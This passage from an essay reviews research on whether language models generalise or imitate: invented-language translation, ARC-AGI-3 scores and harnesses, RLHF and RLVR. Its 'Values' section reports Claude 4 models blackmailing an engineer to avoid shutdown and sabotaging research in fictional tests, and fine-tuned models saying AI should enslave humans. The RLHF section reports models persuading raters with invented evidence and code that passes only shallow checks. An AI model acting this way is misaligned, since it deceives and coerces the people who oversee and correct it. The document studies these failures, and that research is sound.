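The hardest test was translating between two invented languages. In the first, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copies an ending changes the tense. A correct translation had to follow about 15 such rules at once. Every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did, and Qwen with extended reasoning sometimes got it exactly right. In a harder version, the answer consisted mostly of numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo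 and Llama scored zero.

Zimmerman and colleagues say these results refute the "strong" stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. They say the results prove that models can form some abstractions, but are not evidence of reasoning or humanlike understanding. This is reasonable, because it is hard to see how surface patterns alone could produce an exact translation.

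But the more careful sceptic, who expects models to become unreliable as tasks get less familiar, could point to the sharp drop on the harder translation. That version also had slightly more rules, so unfamiliar symbols may not be the only reason for the drop. The evidence is weakest for Llama, the only base model. It didn't use the rare letter pairs reliably more often when it was supposed to write in them than when they only appeared in the prompt.

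### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in spring 2026, requires models to discover the rules and even the goal, whereas these language tests only required them to follow rules. It consists of 135 simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

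In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to use these keys to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner, but nothing on the screen explains this.

The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game. They counted two of their own games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and mostly work in different ways. This gives a fairly clear idea of how much the private games differ from the public ones, but not of how much they differ from a model's training data.

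A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. If a typical person who completes a level needs h actions and the model needs a, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. (The printed formula squares the 1.15 as well, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115 per cent.) Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. The score for a game is

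E = min(C/W, Σₗ l·Sₗ / W)

where W is the total weight of all the levels, C is the weight of the levels the model completed, and Sₗ is its score on level l, or zero if it didn't complete that level. In a game with five levels, W is 15, so a model that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent, however efficient it is. The final score is the average over all games.

The human figures come from more than 450 members of the public, who tried each game only once at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. The tables in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. The number of actions in the formula also comes only from people who completed the level. A score of 100 per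 cent is therefore much better than an average person would get.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why two slightly later models also scored under 1 per cent. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen both turning and dipping by its sixth move, but never combined them to copy the pattern.

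They also mistook the new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves trying to play those. In another game, Opus completed the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It then got stuck on the second level, where this mistake mattered. These failures look a lot like imitation, because the models followed patterns from known games even when those patterns didn't work.

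Later models did much better:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

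All of these scores are for the 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize keeps secret but uses to test models through the companies' servers. The November scores probably come from the providers' harnesses too, since ARC Prize's list gives the higher of the two results for GPT-6.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also needed less experience than people did. In its provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could complete the games.

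The measure counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time before each one without affecting its score. Astra learned from fewer moves than the human players, but its 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while the players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

A model can do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and still do badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. One would expect this gap if some models have learned to solve grid puzzles without becoming much better at learning in general, although the games also require exploration and a longer memory.

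### The argument about harnesses

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. It discards the model's private reasoning after every move, but the model can keep notes in its visible replies. When the record of the game gets too long, the harness also deletes the oldest part.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the test setup forced its models to work out each game again on every turn. OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products. One kept the models' private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of deleting part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on these games.

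Chollet accepted that such settings are fair if they are available to everyone and their developers didn't design them for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged that different settings may make companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of harness.

Astra's results support OpenAI's explanation. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent with private reasoning switched off and 17.5 per cent with a little reasoning. This may be because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thoughts in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. In the provider's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

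In the news article *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that many people had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol scored 7.8 per cent.

The article's comparison is correct, but its title overstates the result. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, even on the easier public games. The harness also gives Astra no instructions on how to play and only lets it remember what it has already worked out, as a person would. Other harnesses give more direct help. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying some of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but left it at zero on another. Much of the credit for that gain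 belongs to the researchers.

### Practice on similar games

A more serious objection is that companies may have trained their models on games like these. The ARC Prize Foundation foresaw this and says its official scores are for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. But the companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't easily check. Anyone can copy the format of the 25 public games to make more, and the example of Gemini and the colour code suggests that models had plenty of practice with the earlier puzzles. There is also a small risk that the semi-private games have leaked, because they pass through the companies' servers during testing.

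ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't say whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. Such training could explain the rapid rise in scores at several companies, but so could general improvements in reasoning and memory.

Practice could teach a model to try each key, look for a goal and expect the next level to add something new, but it would not tell the model the rules of a private game. People who have played many video games have the same advantage. If the private games are as different as the designers intended, a model that completes them efficiently has to work out new rules for itself, even if it has practised doing so. Practice would make the result weaker evidence of general learning ability, because the same model might do badly at an unfamiliar task that isn't a grid game. One way to find out would be to test models on an entirely new kind of game that nobody announced before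 the models were released.

### What a perfect score shows

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It repeated this after Astra's result, which it called "meaningful progress towards generalization". The benchmark's games all have a similar format, fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most problems outside games.

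The result counts against the ARC Prize Foundation's own claim, made in April 2026, that models could reason well only in fields where they had enough knowledge and where a program could check their answers during training. The foundation took their scores of under 1 per cent as a sign that they still had trouble exploring and revising their ideas. By September, a model was completing the secret games in fewer moves than people. The claim can still hold only if companies gave their models a great deal of relevant practice, which is possible but unproven.

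On the scale of novelty used here, the games mostly require new combinations of known parts. The player also has to find out what the parts do and how they fit together, which adds to the difficulty. But the designers limited the games to ideas that small children already have, so even a perfect score can't show that a model can form a new concept. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody can write the answers in advance.

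## What training on human feedback changes

A finished model's benchmark score reflects several stages of training, so researchers measure what one stage contributes by comparing models with and without it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could plausibly lead to either generalisation or imitation, because a rating records which answer someone preferred but not why.

### From comparisons to a reward

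OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. It then sampled four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts and had contractors rank them, which gave 36 pairwise comparisons when there were nine answers.

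These comparisons served to train the reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If A scores two points more than B, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

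In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to maximise

J = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(t) ]

π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before this step. The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned only from the answers people compared. Pan and colleagues explain that the language model's answers move further from those as training continues, so the reward model increasingly has to extrapolate. The third term rewards the model for still predicting passages t of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had lowered scores on some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension.

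Without the third term, the best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with a 10 per cent chance of giving a good answer and a 90 per cent chance of giving a bad one, and the good answer scores one point more. With β = 0.5, the good answer's chance rises to 45 per cent, and with β = 0.25 it rises to 86 per cent.

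RLHF could still teach a model something new, even though it only changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so improving its answers to the training prompts also changes its answers to other prompts, in ways the formula doesn't determine. The model's answers to those other prompts can show whether it has learned a concept or a surface pattern.

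### What people reward

If raters prefer answers that admit uncertainty, a model might learn to express doubt when there is reason for it, or it might just learn to write hedging phrases. InstructGPT sometimes hedged without good reason. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, adds that base models often give probabilities that match how often they are right, and that RLHF can weaken this match. A model could therefore hedge more while its probabilities become a worse guide to its accuracy.

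Reward models learn preferences that extend beyond the people who supplied their training data. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the new contractors' choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the contractors they had trained on. But people can share a preference for the wrong thing. Pan and colleagues also note that small changes in wording can change a reward model's score substantially.

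In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes answers more correct or only more convincing. They had models answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 per cent for the passages and 18.3 per cent for the programs. Some answers supported a false claim with invented evidence, and some programs passed the simple checks people were likely to run but failed other inputs.

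The models became more convincing on new questions, so they were generalising rather than imitating. However, they had learned what persuades a hurried rater, not what makes an answer correct. Raters with more time, or with tools for checking answers, would presumably have rewarded different behaviour.

### Unfamiliar prompts

InstructGPT also provided early evidence of more useful generalisation. Over 96 per cent of its feedback data was in English, and very little involved code. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, apparently continuing a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT also answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, although the example answer in the paper wasn't quite right.

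This suggests that the model had learned something like "do what the prompt asks" and not just how to answer familiar English requests. But Ouyang and colleagues chose the example prompts to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. The model sometimes answered in English when the request was in another language. GPT-3 could also do some of these tasks with careful prompting, so the training may have made an existing ability easier to use. InstructGPT was trained with both written demonstrations and RLHF, so comparing it with GPT-3 can't show which made the difference.

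*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, that had only had supervised fine-tuning (training on demonstrations) with versions that had also had RLHF. One pair learned to summarise Reddit posts and was then tested on news articles. Another learned to follow instructions and was then tested on instructions from other sources and on instructions with several steps that built on each other. GPT-4 judged the results.

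RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning alone, and its advantage was larger when the new prompts were less like the training prompts. This is good evidence that feedback can teach something that applies beyond the training prompts. A model trained on demonstrations learns to reproduce particular summaries of Reddit posts, while a reward for good summaries may depend less on what the post is about. However, the comparison measured GPT-4's preferences. Kirk and colleagues found that these agreed well with people's, but if people reward convincing mistakes, GPT-4 probably will too.

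RLHF also made the models' answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted each other. Some loss of variety follows from the training objective itself. With β set to 0.05, as it was here, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of one answer relative to another by about seven if it scores 0.1 higher. Giving the same answer every time is fine for a sum but not for a short story. More worryingly, answers to different prompts also became more alike on some measures, as one would expect if the model had learned a template. Supervised fine-tuning affects variety too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its finished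 answers.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of an answer's features and that the training data cover those features well enough. The result therefore helps explain why RLHF works on new prompts of a familiar kind, but not why feedback in English should improve answers in French.

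### Superficial alignment

Perhaps a base model already has the relevant abilities and later training only teaches it how to present them. *LIMA* (2023) called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It tested this by fine-tuning the base model LLaMA on just 1,000 varied prompts, with responses all in the style of a helpful assistant. In a comparison summarised in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the resulting model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases.

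The 1,000 examples probably could not have taught the model most of what it needed for those answers. But LIMA used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, and the fact that a small amount of training can produce a good assistant doesn't show that RLHF does nothing more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that LIMA and later studies leave open how much of what a model learns from such training is superficial.

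Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that style can also hide a lack of knowledge. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, again without RLHF. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the new models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of factual knowledge and programming, however, the models barely narrowed the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the training answers. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and starting from a better base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a new style may be enough to make a base model useful if it already has the knowledge, but otherwise makes its mistakes harder to notice.

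More recent models allow a more precise test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information one has to add to a model before it performs well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

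The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the model's parameters. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, so the researchers built many programs and measured their length and performance. They tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, on school mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of the tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for a strong score. By comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter.

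Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B from before and after the later stages of training. The base models could reach strong scores, but their best scores typically required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After the later stages, much shorter programs were enough for the same scores. Those stages had therefore made abilities far easier to use, a substantial change even if the abilities were already there. In Olmo 3 they included reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the result isn't about human feedback alone.

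A short program can also change more than a model's style. The rule for carrying in base 9 takes only a few lines of text, but a model that starts to apply it has gained an important ability. A short prompt could also get a model to produce thousands of memorised answers. The length of a program shows how much someone had to add to the model, but not whether the model then uses a rule.

### Values as a test

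Values are a different test of generalisation, because developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might cause harm. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong should avoid it whether it is chatting or managing a company's email.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". The effect didn't appear when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention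 behind the code must have mattered.

Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, but Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported later in 2025 that reinforcement learning could have the same effect on a reasoning model when the reward favoured bad answers. They also found an internal feature, associated with a "toxic persona", that strongly influenced this behaviour. This finding makes it less clear how the fine-tuned model generalised. It went well beyond its new examples, but it may have done so by imitating the many villains in its pretraining data. Surface features also mattered, since Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked the model to format its answers like code.

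Good behaviour has generalised less readily. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the safety training. Most of that training was RLHF on ordinary chats, which had worked well enough for chatbots, but the tests gave the model tools such as email. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude. The good behaviour it had learned was apparently tied in part to chats and to a character called Claude.

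Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of further training on Sonnet 4, mostly supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often, on average, the model misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
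| The same kind of situation, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data are the most interesting because they look very different from the tests. They contain only conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The model trained on them also did better in a broader automated audit than models trained on situations like the tests. One would expect this if the training had taught the model to apply ethical principles rather than to recognise a particular kind of test.

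It is less certain that the reasons made the difference. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. The rewriting probably improved the reasoning, but it could also have changed other things about the answers. Sonnet 4 could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong before this training, so the training may have taught it to use a concept it already had.

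Kutasov and colleagues got similar results with other methods. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked a little better when the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chats, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. This suggests that variety, as well as reasons, matters in the training data.

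Researchers at Anthropic suggest that examples of good behaviour may fail to teach the principle behind them because the examples fit more than one principle, just as a finite list of sums fits both addition and Kripke's "quus". A model that never blackmails anyone in training may have learned to respect people, or only to avoid blackmail when the request looks like a test. The researchers propose model spec midtraining, which trains the model on documents explaining the intended principles before training it on the examples.

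These methods haven't solved the problem. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This claim is about alignment training in general, not RLHF in particular. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

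Other recent results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised further training to fix ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and the agents could try one method after another against public tests. Claude's developers have no such test for situations they haven't thought of.

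## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds

Human raters sometimes prefer a convincing mistake to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this by using a program to check answers, which is also cheaper than paying people to compare them. But it works only for tasks with checkable answers, and Pan and colleagues list another weakness: the model's answers tend to become less varied.

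In GRPO, the standard algorithm, the model answers the same question several times. If answer i receives the reward rᵢ (usually 1 or 0), its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, earning a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Each answer's score is its reward minus the mean (0.25), divided by the standard deviation (0.43), so the right answers score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, they have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that common algorithms make no progress on a task where the model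 almost never succeeds.

RLVR therefore seems to need a model that can already succeed sometimes. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches such a model anything new or only "sharpens" it, making its best answers more frequent. A sharpened model could still be generalising rather than imitating, because it may have learned a general rule in pretraining but applied it unreliably before RLVR. The debate is mainly about which stage of training an ability comes from.

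### Counting successes over many tries

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Sampling exactly k answers to each problem would give a noisy result, so researchers sample a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct one. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

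A hypothetical base model can solve 80 per cent of the problems in a test, each with a one-in-ten chance per try. Its pass@1 is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent, and its pass@64 is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁶⁴), or about 80 per cent. After RLVR, the model solves 60 per cent of the problems every time and never solves the others, so both figures are 60 per cent.

The trained model is more than seven times as likely as the base model to answer correctly on a single try. But the base model does better when each model gets 14 or more tries and the user can recognise a correct answer. With 64 tries, the trained model fails on a quarter of the problems that the base model solves.

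These totals don't show which problems each model solves. If the base model also solves all of the trained model's 60 per cent, training hasn't enabled the model to solve any new problems. But the 60 per cent could include the 20 per cent that the base model never solves, and then training would have produced a real gain despite the lower pass@64.

### The case for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when each model had one try at a problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when both had more tries, often tens or hundreds. The table shows one run, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems.

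| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model improved almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. After that, it gained another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, which suggests that it was increasingly learning the training problems themselves.

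Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model didn't solve.

With enough tries, a model may guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tries per problem. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Programming problems are harder to pass by guessing, because the code has to pass every test, and the results on them were similar.

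One solution published as correct shows how easily a lucky answer can be accepted. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model set up the right equation but wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, so it still reached the right answer, 73.

The researchers also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Averaged per token, these solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more likely solutions. But a few unlikely steps may barely change this average. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution are each ten times less probable than usual, the average falls by only about 5 per cent, while the solution as a whole becomes 10²⁰ times less probable.

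The pass@k comparison can in principle detect new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions (distillation), and it stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries.

If RLVR only sharpens a model, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by changing how they sampled answers from a base model. Ordinary sampling produces a text x with probability p(x). They aimed to sample x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1, which favours the more probable texts more strongly.

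Suppose a model chooses method A for a problem 40 per cent of the time and always continues it in the same way. It chooses method B 60 per cent of the time and splits evenly between three continuations, so each complete solution using B has a probability of 20 per cent. Setting α = 2 squares the probability of each complete solution. Method A then has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and method B has 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model becomes more likely to choose A. Squaring only the probabilities of the first choice would have favoured B even more. Raising the probabilities of complete solutions to a power therefore favours a start that leads to one likely solution over a start that leads to many less likely ones.

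Calculating these weights for every possible text would take far too long. The program instead writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. It then accepts or rejects the new version, depending mostly on the probability the model assigns to each version. With three small models from 2024, the method nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and did better on a programming test, without any training or answer checker. It also kept the answers varied.

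Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some models improved even when the rewards had little or nothing to do with whether the answers were right. This is hard to explain if RLVR mainly teaches mathematics, because such rewards can't teach a model which methods work. They may instead bring out something the model learned in pretraining.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. Both times, the model always chose its most probable next token. When the researchers sampled answers from the original model instead, it solved 23.5 per cent of the problems on one try, 78 per cent within eight and all 29 within 64. The model could therefore already solve every one of these problems some of the time before RLVR. But a model that already succeeds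 almost a quarter of the time needs only a modest improvement, so this result is weak evidence about harder problems.

In a related model, much of the apparent gain came from formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. Du and colleagues got a similar gain without RLVR by strengthening internal features for things like step breaks and mathematical notation.

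### Reasoning after "Okay" and "Chicken"

Choosing the first words of a base model's answer can make it much more accurate. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) set the first two tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest. Starting Olmo 3 7B's answers with a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 per cent. A version trained with RLVR scored 75 per cent. Starting Qwen3-14B's answers with "Alright," raised its accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent.

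RLVR made the same openings more common. For Olmo, the probability of this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models mostly made similar next-token predictions when given the same preceding text.

The training data partly explains this. In the late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83 per cent of the artificial worked solutions began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and trained the model on it again. When its answers started with "Chicken", this model was 37.2 per cent accurate, compared with 2.4 per cent for a model trained on the unedited sample. The second model tended to take the word literally, and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets.

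The opening word signals a kind of document, so the model is clearly imitating its training data in this respect. But the word "chicken" contains no mathematics, so the model still has to solve the problem, which it may do by adapting a remembered solution or by applying a general method. The experiment also shows that "base model" can be a misleading name. Olmo 3 had trained on many worked solutions before RLVR began, so finding that RLVR added little doesn't mean that the model learned to reason from ordinary web text.

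### The case for new abilities

The sharpening results depend on the training method, and rewarding correct answers need not cause the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found. Tuyls and colleagues gave extra reward to answers whose internal representations differed from those of the other answers in the group. With this bonus, a Qwen model no longer fell behind its starting version when both had many tries. On the 2024 AIME problems, its pass@80 matched the pass@256 of the same model after ordinary GRPO.

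In the 2025 study ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported large gains on artificial reasoning tasks that the base model did badly on. They argued that long training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR can teach models to combine skills they already have. They used functions that change strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g moves every letter one place along the alphabet. A model may be able to apply each function separately but fail to work out f(g(x)), which means applying g first and then f. After reinforcement learning, models could work out combinations that were absent from their training and that the base model couldn't work out.

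Later studies found that this depends on how the model starts out. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 functions and also found large gains on combinations of different lengths. But *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of arithmetic problems, found that a model that knew the separate skills did not improve from training on chains of three to five parts unless earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains.

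In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models that went straight to reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3 per cent accuracy, probably because a model that never completes a chain never gets a reward. Models that first trained on worked examples of combined functions reached 40 to 48 per cent, and then 50 to 61 per cent after reinforcement learning. Training only on separate skills may not be enough either. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that such training didn't reliably carry over to tasks that combined the skills, while training on the combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

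### Changed rules and new strategies

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game. The player combines four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 4, a 3 and a 2, the solution changes from 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 to 13 + 4 × 2 + 3.

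They also trained the model to follow directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", during training, but had to use relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks. The table shows success rates for the card game and the accuracy of individual moves for navigation, both under the changed rules.

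| Task | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
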